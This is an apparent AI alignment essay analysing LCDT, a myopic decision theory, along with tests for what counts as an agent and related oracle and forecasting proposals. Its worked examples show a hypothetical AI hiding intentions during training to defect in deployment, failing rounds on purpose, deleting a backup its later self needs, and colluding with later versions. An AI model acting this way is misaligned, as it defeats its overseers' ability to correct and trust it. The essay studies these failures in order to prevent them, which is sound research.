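Under Dennett's intentional stance, something counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" and "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

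The real Hugh passes easily. If he has promised to collect his daughter at four, we can predict his location then far better from the promise than from any feasible calculation based on his neurons. The simulated Hugh and each Hugh in the tree pass for the same reason. The lookup table also passes, because nobody could search its 10^143 rows, but anyone who knows Hugh can guess roughly what it will output.

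However, usefulness depends on who is predicting. An observer with enough computing power could predict Hugh's movements from his neurons and would gain nothing by thinking about his promises. A human observer has to think about the whole man anyway, so the neuron-level description causes no trouble there, but it might for a very capable AI system.

If the system instead imitated people's generous use of the stance, as Shimi and Hubinger suggested, its verdicts would no longer depend on its own computing power. But people formed these habits on things they can see and hear, so the verdict would depend largely on how someone chose to display the simulation. Most people would probably call the simulated Hugh an agent if they read a transcript of his thoughts, but they would have little to go on if they saw the same process as columns of numbers in a computer's memory.

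Predicting how a person would classify a process also risks a regress, because the most accurate way to do it may be to simulate that person, which would give the system another simulated human to classify. A simple trained classifier might avoid this, but it would have to extrapolate from examples such as dogs, cars and thermostats to patterns that no human has labelled.

### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

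Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device explanation states directly what a system does in response to each input. An agent explanation states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + R)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and R is its probability averaged over the possible reactive devices.

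One test for agenthood, which calculates the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device, was tried on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the square ahead and the last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test classed it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The test also classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The test can therefore recognise an agent that plans as imperfectly as a human.

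The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so the table, the simulation and the real Hugh get the same result if they give the same answers to the same questions. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play well without looking ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. By that reasoning, the lookup table is also an agent.

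The test doesn't depend on what is inside a system, which helps in the neuron-level case because describing Hugh neuron by neuron doesn't change anything he says or does. But Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. The classification depends on that choice, since Hugh is an agent but each of his neurons is a device that fires under certain conditions. In an HCH tree, the system could be one Hugh, a branch or the whole tree. A causal model made only of neurons doesn't show where Hugh begins and ends, so the test can't close the neuron-level loophole unless something else supplies that boundary.

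The evidence may also arrive too late, because the imitator has to choose a simulated Hugh's settings before that Hugh makes any choices. Suppose the probability that he is an agent starts at 50 per cent, and each choice he makes is 1.6 times as probable on the agent explanations as on the device ones. The probability rises to 62 per cent after one choice and 99 per cent after ten. The imitator could rely on the records of earlier simulated Hughs, but only if the new settings don't make this one very different from them.

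The result also depends on the prior. One standard prior favours explanations that a short computer program can express, however long the program takes to run. Adding a general planning program to the goal turns any agent explanation into a device explanation, so the device explanation is longer by at most the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises long running times. This has the opposite problem that almost everything may look like an agent, because they don't penalise agent explanations for the time spent planning. To correct this, they suggest penalising complex goals more heavily.

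They also mention a prior that reflects the observer's own computational limits. This could be dangerous for LCDT, because a faster imitator might be able to compute the mechanical explanation of a person easily enough to prefer it. Agent tags would then disappear as the system became more capable.

### Changing what an agent's actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They argue that a test based only on actual behaviour may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug. Under their definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

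The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the cheese's placement so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

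To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position includes how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the right-hand square changes an ordinary variable, while moving the cheese for a whole series of trials, so that the mouse can adapt, changes a mechanism.

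The discovery procedure then works by experiment:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. Where the mechanism of V responds to the mechanism of W, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake.
3. Stop V from affecting anything. If its mechanism no longer responds to W's, V was adapting because of its effects.
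4. If W and V pass both checks, label V a decision and W a utility.

The mouse's choice passes the test with respect to the cheese. The choice also responds to the ice, but only when the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore classifies position as a means and cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and can learn about each change.

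This test looks well suited to software, where experiments are easy to run, but its basic version needs very many of them. With 20 ordinary variables and 20 mechanisms, each with two possible values, checking every arrow could take about 430 trillion comparisons, though Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist. A more basic difficulty is that the imitator would have to run a simulated Hugh many times in many altered worlds to find out whether running him creates an agent.

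### What counts as the world for a simulated human

An experimenter can change the effects of the mouse's actions by moving the cheese. What to change for a simulated Hugh is less obvious, because his answers affect his simulated room, the other simulated Hughs, the imitator's output and eventually a reader outside the computer.

Suppose the experimenter arranges for readers to do the opposite of whatever Hugh advises. The simulated Hugh can't notice this, and if he starts afresh for every question, as the people in HCH do, he can't learn it from repeated trials as the mouse does. He never adapts, so by this test he isn't an agent. But if the experimenter puts a notice in his room explaining the change, he will reverse his advice, which makes him an agent by the same test. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is so easy to tell them about a change, which favours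 the version with the notice.

The notice also makes the lookup table count as an agent under the definition. The table has a row for every possible question, including questions that begin with "Readers will do the opposite of what you say", and in those rows it lists Hugh's reversed advice. The claim that Hugh adapts while the table only follows its rows depends on how each produces its answers, which the definition doesn't require us to examine.

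Kenton and colleagues discuss a related ambiguity with thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They conclude that the thermostat is an agent only if its creation process is counted as part of it. They say the same of most trained reinforcement learning policies, which don't change after training. They think the analysis should often include the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour.

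A simulated Hugh also has a creation process. If developers fitted him to the real Hugh's answers, and the real Hugh then changed, refitting would change the simulation too. Including this process in the test would make the simulation count as an agent even without a notice, but the table and a simple formula fitted to Hugh's answers would count as agents too. The imitator would then have no untagged methods left to improve.

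The procedure also wrongly assigns all decisions to one agent when several agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues found this in a model of a robot helping a human. The Hughs in an HCH tree share a goal too, since they all want to answer the question at the top. The error is harmless for LCDT, because LCDT cuts the arrow into every tagged decision regardless of whose it is.

A more serious error occurs when Anna's choice affects only Ben's utility, while Ben's choice affects both his own utility and Anna's. Anna may still behave strategically, because Ben's best choice can depend on her general policy even if he doesn't see what she chooses. The procedure assumes that agents don't strategise in this way, so it labels her choice as an ordinary event. A hidden planner inside an imitator could fit this pattern. Its predictions affect the imitator's score, and the imitator's choice of which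 program to keep affects both that score and the planner's goal. The procedure might therefore miss a program that predicts Hugh honestly only to stay in use.

For the real Hugh, the procedure's result can depend on how he learns about a change. If he practises for weeks with a button that now works the other way, the connections between his neurons change, so the mechanisms of some neurons adapt and the procedure could label those neurons as decisions. If someone tells him about the change instead, the news may change which neurons fire without much changing the rules by which they fire, so no single neuron's mechanism would adapt even though Hugh does.

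Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables can affect whether their procedure finds an agent. Their example is an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. A detailed description of this system contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and both are accurate. But a diagram that includes the critic's decision and treats the actor as a mechanism wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A causal model of Hugh could go wrong in the same way if it mixed levels of detail, tagging one part of his thinking but not the part that acts on it.

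### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the mouse's situation can appear in the same causal structure with or without the label "mechanism" on some variables. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the labels are there. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labels and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score:

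score = average log-probability of the system's choices under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random guessing

Each level of skill has its own goal-based model, which is as random as it can be while still achieving that much of the goal. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best such model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

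LCDT needs a threshold because it either cuts an arrow or leaves it, even though a graded score seems to suit a subject with so many borderline cases. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. If the threshold were 1, ten choices by the mediocre mouse would pass with a total of 1.9, while a single perfect choice would fail with 0.69. A large HCH tree could pass because it contains many decisions, even if each simulated Hugh failed. Dividing by the number of decisions would help, but designers would first have to settle what counts as one decision in a continuous process such as thinking.

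The score also needs a target, which is something the system might be trying to affect. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. A simulated Hugh therefore needs a target beyond his answers, such as whether they solve the reader's problem. If the imitator discards his answer, he can't affect the reader and scores zero on that target, however hard he thought. He could still score highly on a target inside his simulated room.

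Easy tasks also lower the score. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues measured how goal-directed the best possible policy was towards the reward. It scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence that a system was trying. They warn that a low score may mean only that someone tested for the wrong goal. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting agents than for showing that a process is not an agent.

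This test would be difficult to use inside a running computation because it requires running different policies in the system's environment, and it may be too slow for complex systems. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply it to neural networks by using the network's internal states as the target. That is closer to what an imitator would need, although someone would still have to choose which internal process to treat as the decision-maker.

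### Choosing a frame of reference

On the four cases, the tests give these verdicts:

| Test | Lookup table | Simulated Hugh | Simulated HCH tree | Real Hugh as neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Agent | Agent | Each Hugh, perhaps also the tree | Agent, if the observer considers the whole man |
| Agent or device | Same as Hugh | Agent, after enough evidence | Depends on the boundary | Agent inside one boundary, many devices inside others |
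| Adapting to changed effects | Agent, if a notice counts | Agent, if a notice counts | Decisions found, but assigned to one agent | Depends on the variables and on how he learns |
| Goal-directedness score | Same as Hugh | Depends on the target | Maximum rises with the number of decisions | Depends on which neurons form the decision |

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such disagreements are unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of these choices a reference frame.

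Whether the lookup table is adaptive depends on what counts as adaptation. It is a fixed rule that maps inputs to actions, so it adapts if doing different things in different situations is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. Goals are also hard to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.

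Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument for this and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument is convincing for thermostats and lookup tables, but less so for people. A frame in which the real Hugh is not an agent may be logically possible, but it would be a poor one for predicting him. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that we might choose between frames by how useful they are for prediction, but leave open which principle is best.

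LCDT could use a frame that its designers fixed, even if the verdict would differ in other frames. But the designers would have to fix the frame before they know what variables the system will learn. If the system or its training can choose the frame, the incentives to drop tags also apply to that choice.

### What finite factored sets could add

Hubinger hoped to divide nodes correctly using finite factored sets, a framework by Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher. An ordinary causal diagram starts with a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant starts with a set of possible outcomes and treats any way of sorting them into groups as a variable. Some variables serve as factors, chosen so that picking one value for each factor gives exactly one outcome. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history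 is contained in the other's.

Suppose an imitator chooses a coarse or fine setting, and a chance event has three possible results. These two factors give six outcomes. If the simulated neurons and the answer they produce depend on both factors, both come after the setting. The answer groups the outcomes more coarsely than the neurons do, so both can appear in the same model without conflict. A version of LCDT built on this framework might identify a group of neurons as a finer description of a tagged decision and protect that group too.

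The framework can also infer an order from data. Suppose a switch is on 30 per cent of the time, and a lamp matches it 90 per cent of the time whichever way it is set. Whether the two match is then independent of the switch but not of the lamp, since they match 79 per cent of the time when the lamp is on and 95 per cent when it is off. If this pattern is not a coincidence, the switch comes before the lamp. A causal diagram with only the switch and the lamp would fit the same data with the arrow in either direction.

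The factored-set framework can order variables, but it doesn't identify any of them as somebody's choice. Even six outcomes give 203 variables, one for each way of grouping them. Shimi and Hubinger wrote that they had not looked into the approach in detail. They would also have to redefine LCDT's cut, since a factored set has no arrows.

Garrabrant's framework removes one problem in Collman's kite example but leaves another. In the example, LCDT's choice depended on whether the diagram linked the kite's existence to the agent's action or to the person's options. If the person can fly the kite exactly when the agent hasn't burned it, "the kite is unburned" and "the person can fly it" group the outcomes identically. Garrabrant's framework therefore treats them as one variable, and the discrepancy between the two diagrams disappears. But then the agent can't be indifferent to its effect on the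 person's options while still caring whether the kite exists, a conflict that the framework makes explicit but doesn't resolve.

This supports Collman's view that a better representation of the model would not answer his objections. An accurate simulation of Hugh would still behave like Hugh, and useful routines would still occasionally turn into agents.

### Certifying only clear non-agents

If no test can classify every case, designers could use one that only certifies some processes as definitely not agents, and LCDT would tag everything else. Yudkowsky proposed a test of this form in 2008, called a nonperson predicate. He was concerned that an AI system might create conscious people while modelling humans, and then delete them. His test would return either "not a person" or "don't know", and would never return "not a person" for an actual person.

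Personhood in his sense differs from agency in LCDT's sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency based on Kenton and colleagues' and calls it functional agency, to distinguish it from questions about experience. A process might be an agent in this sense without being conscious, so LCDT would need its own version of the test.

Existing tests don't help much in certifying that a process is not an agent. A low goal-directedness score doesn't show that a process has no goals, and a process that fails to adapt in one experiment might adapt in another. A certificate would have to rest on how the process works, for example on a proof that it only does fixed arithmetic and never compares options. It would also have to be close to infallible, because training can select for agents that the test wrongly passes.

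Certifying parts one at a time would fail because none of the real Hugh's neurons is an agent, so the test would have to certify groups of parts. But if a part passes only when no group containing it is an agent, no part of the imitator passes, since the whole imitator is an agent and contains every part. Designers would have to specify which groups matter, which is the boundary problem again.

If researchers manage to certify programs as free of agents, an arithmetic routine, a spelling program and a small statistical formula might all pass. A large neural network probably wouldn't, even if it contained no agents, because nobody could prove it. LCDT would then tag the network's answers, and the imitator would not use them, just as it does not use a working model of Hugh. This would make the imitator less accurate even if the network were harmless.

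Using only parts certified as non-agents might be acceptable for narrow work that those parts can do well. It would limit an imitation of HCH much more, because the processes most likely to predict what a thoughtful person would say about a new problem are also the hardest to certify.

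## Copies and later versions of the agent itself

LCDT needs no test of agenthood for the agent's own later decisions, because its definition already tags them as an agent's. But someone still has to specify where one decision ends and the next begins. For a system that thinks in steps before it answers, that boundary determines whether it has any reason to plan its own thinking.

### Why the agent's own later decisions have tags

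If a human overseer decides whether to retrain a system, tagging the overseer's decision as an agent node is enough to remove the motive for deceptive alignment. But in much of training, a program automatically scores the system's answers and gradient descent adjusts its parameters. Neither is an agent, so the only node left to tag under LCDT is the system's own later decision.

Suppose a system gets 1 point for defecting in training and 10 points if its later self defects in deployment. If it defects in training, the training process corrects its later self nine times in ten. Under CDT, holding back scores 10 and defecting scores 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the system hides its intentions. Under LCDT, the system assumes the same chance of later defection whichever option it chooses. If its prior probability of holding back is 80 per cent, that chance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Holding back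 then scores 8.2 and defecting scores 9.2, so the system defects in training, where its developers can see it.

Designers could try to build a system that gives no weight to later rewards, but Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a way this could fail. Suppose pressing a button loses the system 1 point now and gains it 10 points at the next step. A system that cares only about the current step may still press the button, because it may reason that its earlier self thinks exactly as it does. If it presses now, its earlier self probably pressed too, so it gets 10 points from the earlier press and loses only 1 for its own. Such reasoning, known as superrationality, could also support deception, since even a small chance of deployment might be worth a great deal to the system. LCDT, like CDT, rules out this reasoning by counting only what the present action causes.

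However, LCDT is stricter than CDT about the agent's future. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent should treat its future acts like those of another agent, because it directly controls only its present choice. A CDT agent can influence its later self as it might influence a colleague, for example by leaving a note. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the decisions of its later self or any other agent, so it sees no point in leaving one.

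### Where one decision ends

Suppose an imitator that thinks in steps can first write a note listing the three smaller results that Hugh would use, but loses 0.05 points for doing so. The note raises the chance that its later answer matches HCH's from 0.5 to 0.9. CDT scores writing the note at 0.85 and skipping it at 0.5. If writing the note and giving the answer are separate decisions, LCDT cuts the link between them, so the imitator skips the note to save 0.05 points, whatever its prior.

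If the designers treat the whole deliberation as one decision, LCDT compares complete plans and chooses to write the note. This gives the agent a very rich set of single actions, which one reader of a later commentary on LCDT suspected an agent would need to be useful under LCDT. But LCDT then has no effect on how one step of the deliberation influences the next.

A variant of the five-round Iterated Imitation game shows the danger. Suppose a simple program replaces the human in the last round and copies the agent's pick if the agent missed the first four matches. Playing well is worth 9 points and missing those four matches is worth 10, so an agent that chooses all five picks in one decision misses them on purpose. LCDT doesn't prevent this because the program isn't tagged as an agent, so the causal link from the decision to the program stays in place.

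If each pick is a separate decision, the agent loses 1 point by failing in the first round. Failing then gains it 5 points on average in the last round, but only if it also misses the next three matches, which it treats as beyond its influence. It therefore fails on purpose only if its prior probability of missing all three is above 20 per cent.

The same ambiguity affects internal copies. An imitator of HCH might answer a smaller question by running its own program on it, much as Hugh consults another Hugh. Designers could count that run as a step in the present decision or as another agent's decision. The imitator can choose the copy's settings sensibly if the run counts as a step, but LCDT gives it no reason to provide enough time or memory if the run counts as another agent's decision.

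Hubinger told Collman that every theory based on CDT has trouble dividing a decision into smaller computations, but he didn't give an example. Schwarz discusses one, a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. You can take a closed box alone or with an open, empty box. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in the closed box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. Before anyone opens the box, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. Betting "right" wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. Betting "wrong" wins $75 if it was wrong and loses $25 if it wasn't.

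| Plan | Payoff if the predictor expected one box | Payoff if it expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If choosing the boxes and placing the bet are two decisions, you should bet "right", because by then you have chosen your boxes and the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice. Schwarz thinks you should therefore take one box and expect $125. But if you choose the boxes and the bet together, CDT recommends against that plan, because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more whatever the prediction was. So CDT's advice depends on whether the model contains one decision or two.

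Schwarz's explanation is that the two models describe different powers. Someone faces one decision if they control both choices at once, and two if they have to make them at different times. Designers can use this principle to draw the diagram, but with software they also decide what the system controls. They can let it fix a long program of steps at the start, or make it choose each step as it comes. This design choice matters more under LCDT than under CDT, because CDT's advice is usually the same either way, while LCDT cuts a link wherever one decision prepares for another.

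### Two priors and a paperclip factory

Whether an LCDT agent starts a paperclip factory depends on what it expects its later self to do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who raised this in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, contrasted two priors:

- **Do nothing:** the agent expects never to act again, and its designers prevent it from ever revising that expectation.
- **Carry on:** the agent expects to make later decisions in much the same way as the present one.

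Only the carry-on prior gives the agent a reason to lay the foundations. Shimi and Hubinger describe this as acausal cooperation with a future self, because the agent relies on its later decisions without trying to influence them. The do-nothing prior rules out the factory, but Byrnes worried that it would also stop the agent from gathering background knowledge.

To see how strong the expectation has to be, suppose a factory is worth 100 points and takes ten stages to build, and the agent loses 10 points by starting. If the agent expects to complete each of the other nine stages with probability 0.9, the chance of a finished factory is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Starting is then worth about 39 points on average, well above the 10 lost, so the agent starts. If it expects to complete each stage with probability 0.5, the chance is about 0.2 per cent and it doesn't start. The agent needs a probability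 of at least about 77 per cent per stage for starting to be worthwhile. Shimi and Hubinger thought such plans required "a very specific prior", and suggested that describing these priors would be a first step towards ruling the plans out. In this example, though, any agent that is fairly confident of carrying on would start building.

An agent that expects to keep building will start and then keep building, and one that expects to do nothing will do nothing. Both priors turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the agent should have. If the agent learned its prior from its own record, early habits could become permanent. This may be why the agent must never update Byrnes's do-nothing prior, since the agent's first useful act would be evidence against that prior.

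The carry-on prior also restores the dangerous plans more fully than the useful ones. The unfinished walls stay up whatever the later self thinks, so they can contribute to a plan. A written conclusion helps only if the later self reads it and chooses differently as a result, and LCDT removes that causal link under either prior. An imitator might sort a file if it expects to start a program later that reads the file and sends its result straight to the output, but it has no reason to record an idea for its later self to consider. Holtman expected LCDT to leave an agent with "a hugely impaired planning ability" on ordinary tasks that reward a sequence of actions, and thought the extent of the impairment would depend partly on the prior.

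Hubinger's choice of goal makes the factory less of a worry, because an imitator scored only on matching HCH's answer to the current question gains nothing from a factory next year. However, the imitator does need to think in stages, and neither prior gives it a good reason to do so.

### An agent that deletes itself

An LCDT agent may harm its later self for a small gain, as well as fail to help it. In Collman's example, an agent deletes itself to free up disk space. Suppose the agent expects its next answer to be right with probability 0.9, a right answer is worth 1 point, and free disk space is worth 0.01 points. LCDT scores keeping the program at 0.9 and deleting it at 0.91, because it assigns the later answer the same probabilities whether or not the program still exists to produce it.

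Collman noticed that the result depends on the diagram, as it does with the burnt kite. If an arrow runs straight from the deletion to the available memory, the agent expects to gain space. If the arrow runs through the amount of memory that the later self will use, and that amount is modeled as part of the later self, LCDT cuts the link and the agent expects no gain from the deletion. Designers could prevent the deletion by drawing the diagram the second way, but they would have to anticipate every such case.

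Hubinger replies that developers would see this in training and correct it. This is convincing for complete deletion, which nobody could overlook, but less convincing for smaller acts of the same kind. For example, the agent might delete a backup that its later self will need in one task out of 10,000. In a thousand training tasks, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the backup will be needed. Developers can see the deletion in the records, since the agent has no motive to hide it, but they may mistake it for sensible cleanup.

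LCDT doesn't provide a correction either. Shimi said he didn't know how to fix a bad incentive once training had revealed it. Hubinger's remedy is to imitate HCH. This constrains the answers the imitator gives, but the backup is part of how it computes those answers, and HCH has no corresponding file. An imitator that manages its own memory could still delete things its later computation needs.

### Two ways to relax the cut

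Shimi and Hubinger's softer rule, LCDT[N], is ordinary LCDT when N is 0 and approaches CDT as N grows. The hope is that some value of N would allow some useful influence but no deception. They found that even N = 1, which lets influence pass through one other decision, fails.

In Iterated Imitation, each of the agent's early picks directly affects the human's pick in the last round, with no other decision in between, so LCDT[1] fails the early rounds on purpose. In the (N,M)-Deception problem, LCDT[1] takes into account its effect on the overseer, so it no longer defects every time.

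Counting decisions is a poor way to limit an imitator's influence on internal copies and simulated people, because the imitator runs all of them and can affect each one directly, however far down the HCH tree. LCDT[1] would let the imitator freeze the top Hugh so that he always gave the same answer. But if the imitator improved a Hugh lower down, the benefit would have to pass through him and then through the Hugh who asked him, and LCDT[1] cuts that path at the second Hugh. LCDT therefore permits the simplest kind of tampering while hiding much of the benefit of better help.

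Collman suggested relaxing the cut for some kinds of agent. He gave each LCDT agent a level and allowed an agent at level n to influence only LCDT agents at higher levels. An imitator at level 1 could create a helper at level 2, choose its settings and give it a smaller question. The helper could do the same with agents at level 3. It couldn't count any influence on the imitator or on humans as a reason to act, so it would have no motive to deceive them. Collman hoped this would let each agent pass on the guarantee against deception to the agents it created.

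Under this rule, the imitator could steer a copy of itself only if the copy had a higher level. It couldn't steer a simulated Hugh at all, because Hugh reasons like a human and doesn't follow LCDT. Helpers might make it easier to simulate HCH without simulating people, but the imitator would still need to predict what a person would say.

Designers might try to restore step-by-step thinking by raising the agent's level after each decision. Today's agent could then leave a note for tomorrow's. But it could also behave well during automatic training so that tomorrow's agent keeps the same goal, the plan that the tags on later decisions were meant to prevent.

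Collman wrote that his proposal "probably doesn't work" and that it doesn't address the problem of side-effect agents, since an agent that arises by accident needn't follow LCDT at any level. The imitator would also have to know that a helper follows LCDT and has the right level, which is harder to establish than whether the helper is an agent.

Copies that somebody else runs can influence an agent even under the full rule. A hostile party could simulate a thousand copies of an LCDT agent and use a simple, untagged program to reward them for a certain action. The real agent might then take that action because it can't tell whether it is one of the copies.

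### A model that predicts its own next prediction

Recursive forecasting, an AI safety proposal that Arun described in April 2026, deliberately uses later versions of a system. It concerns a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. If developers ask such a model in August who will win an election in November, they can't check the answer for three months. If they reward a convincing answer immediately, they may get polished reasoning instead of an accurate forecast.

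The proposal replaces the long forecast with a chain of short ones:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its October forecast.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast. Developers reward the August answer according to how well it matches this one.
3. On 7 October, it predicts the winner, and developers use that forecast to reward the September answer.
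4. On 7 November, they reward the October forecast according to the actual result.

The model has an incentive to be accurate in October because its reward depends on the result. In September, the best way to predict an accurate October forecast is to estimate the result, and the same applies in August. Without the check against the real result, the model could give any answer that it expected to keep giving.

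Errors can still build up. Suppose the true chance of a win is 50 per cent, and a bias towards optimism adds two percentage points to each forecast. The October forecast is then 52 per cent. The September forecast predicts the October one and adds the bias again, giving 54, and the August forecast is 56. Arun expects training to correct such a bias, because it produces a visible error at every step. This training resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each estimate towards the next one. If the August forecast were 60 per cent and the September one 70, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the August forecast to 61. In recursive forecasting, though, the rewards are mainly meant to get the model to use abilities it already has.

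The chain also gives the model a reason to influence its later self. Suppose it can attach an argument to its August forecast that raises the chance of its September self repeating that forecast from 70 to 95 per cent. A CDT model attaches the argument even if it is misleading, but an LCDT model has no reason to, because it treats the September forecast as beyond its influence. The LCDT model can still predict the September forecast, as the chain requires, because predicting a decision doesn't require influencing it. This makes forecasting a better fit for LCDT than thinking in steps. The drawback is that the August model also has no reason to leave useful research for its September self.

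Publishing a forecast might change how people vote and so make the forecast come true. In August, tagging the model's later forecast is enough to remove any motive to exploit this. The model's reward depends only on matching the September forecast, and LCDT cuts any effect on that forecast, including effects through voters and opinion polls. In October, the reward depends on the election itself, so the voters need tags too. Even with those tags, the forecast can affect the vote, as in the example of the AI companies.

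Arun also worries that the model might collude with its later versions to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this is, because repeatedly answering one question gives a model few ways to shape the world. Self-fulfilling forecasts may become much harder to prevent if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

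## Decision rules that limit influence without identifying agents

LCDT needs a list of agents because it cuts influence at their decisions. Designers could instead cut influence at a point that is easier to identify, such as the end of a time step, the channel that carries the system's answers, or the system's own software. Several rules of this kind are older than LCDT.

### A time limit

An agent with time-limited myopia counts only the reward for its present step. In reinforcement learning, designers usually set this through a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A factor of 0.9 makes 10 points two steps away worth 8.1 now, and a factor of zero makes them worth nothing. Designers have to define where a step ends, but they don't have to find any simulated agents.

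A zero discount doesn't remove every reason to act for the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested it on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. It receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

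Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time. A basic learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero did so, but another standard algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Because it mostly repeats the action with the highest current estimate, it usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection, although defecting would earn more in any given round. The algorithm credits the present action with a reward that came from the previous one, and it never looks ahead.

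Krueger and colleagues found a second way the incentive can return. They trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner had a discount factor of zero, but those that happened to cooperate could score better and get copied. Moving the learners between separate copies of the game, so that one learner's investment benefited another, mostly fixed this, but the method worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

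A more capable system could arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning. In a discussion of oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), one participant warned that a myopic oracle could still influence the world over time if it used an acausal decision theory. A system using such a theory considers what its choice reveals about other choices, as well as what it causes.

This is the reasoning behind Xu and Hubinger's button example. Suppose an oracle forecasts the price of grain every morning and cares only about that day's accuracy. It may still distort today's forecast to make traders more predictable tomorrow, because it expects that yesterday's oracle chose the same way and so made traders more predictable today. Under CDT, it would have no reason to do this.

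Another participant thought oracles would be myopic by default. The first thought this more likely than not, but saw nothing in training that pushed towards myopia and no way to guarantee it. A third cited a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, including Hubinger, in which language models gave answers that favoured long-term gains and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Such answers are weak evidence of how the models make decisions, but they are a reason not to assume that the models follow CDT.

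Even with the right decision theory, a time limit doesn't protect simulated humans. If an imitator adjusts its simulation and gives its answer within one step, it takes into account all of the adjustment's effects on the simulated Hugh. It will choose the fine simulation over the coarse one, but also freeze Hugh if it is scored on matching its own model. If each adjustment is a separate step, the imitator has no incentive to make useful adjustments, because their benefit comes later.

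### The system's output

Holtman pointed out that LCDT cuts the last link in a chain of influence on a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle cuts the first. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described such an oracle in 2017. On randomly chosen occasions, a device erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle is scored only on those occasions, by comparing its answer with what happens. It therefore gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

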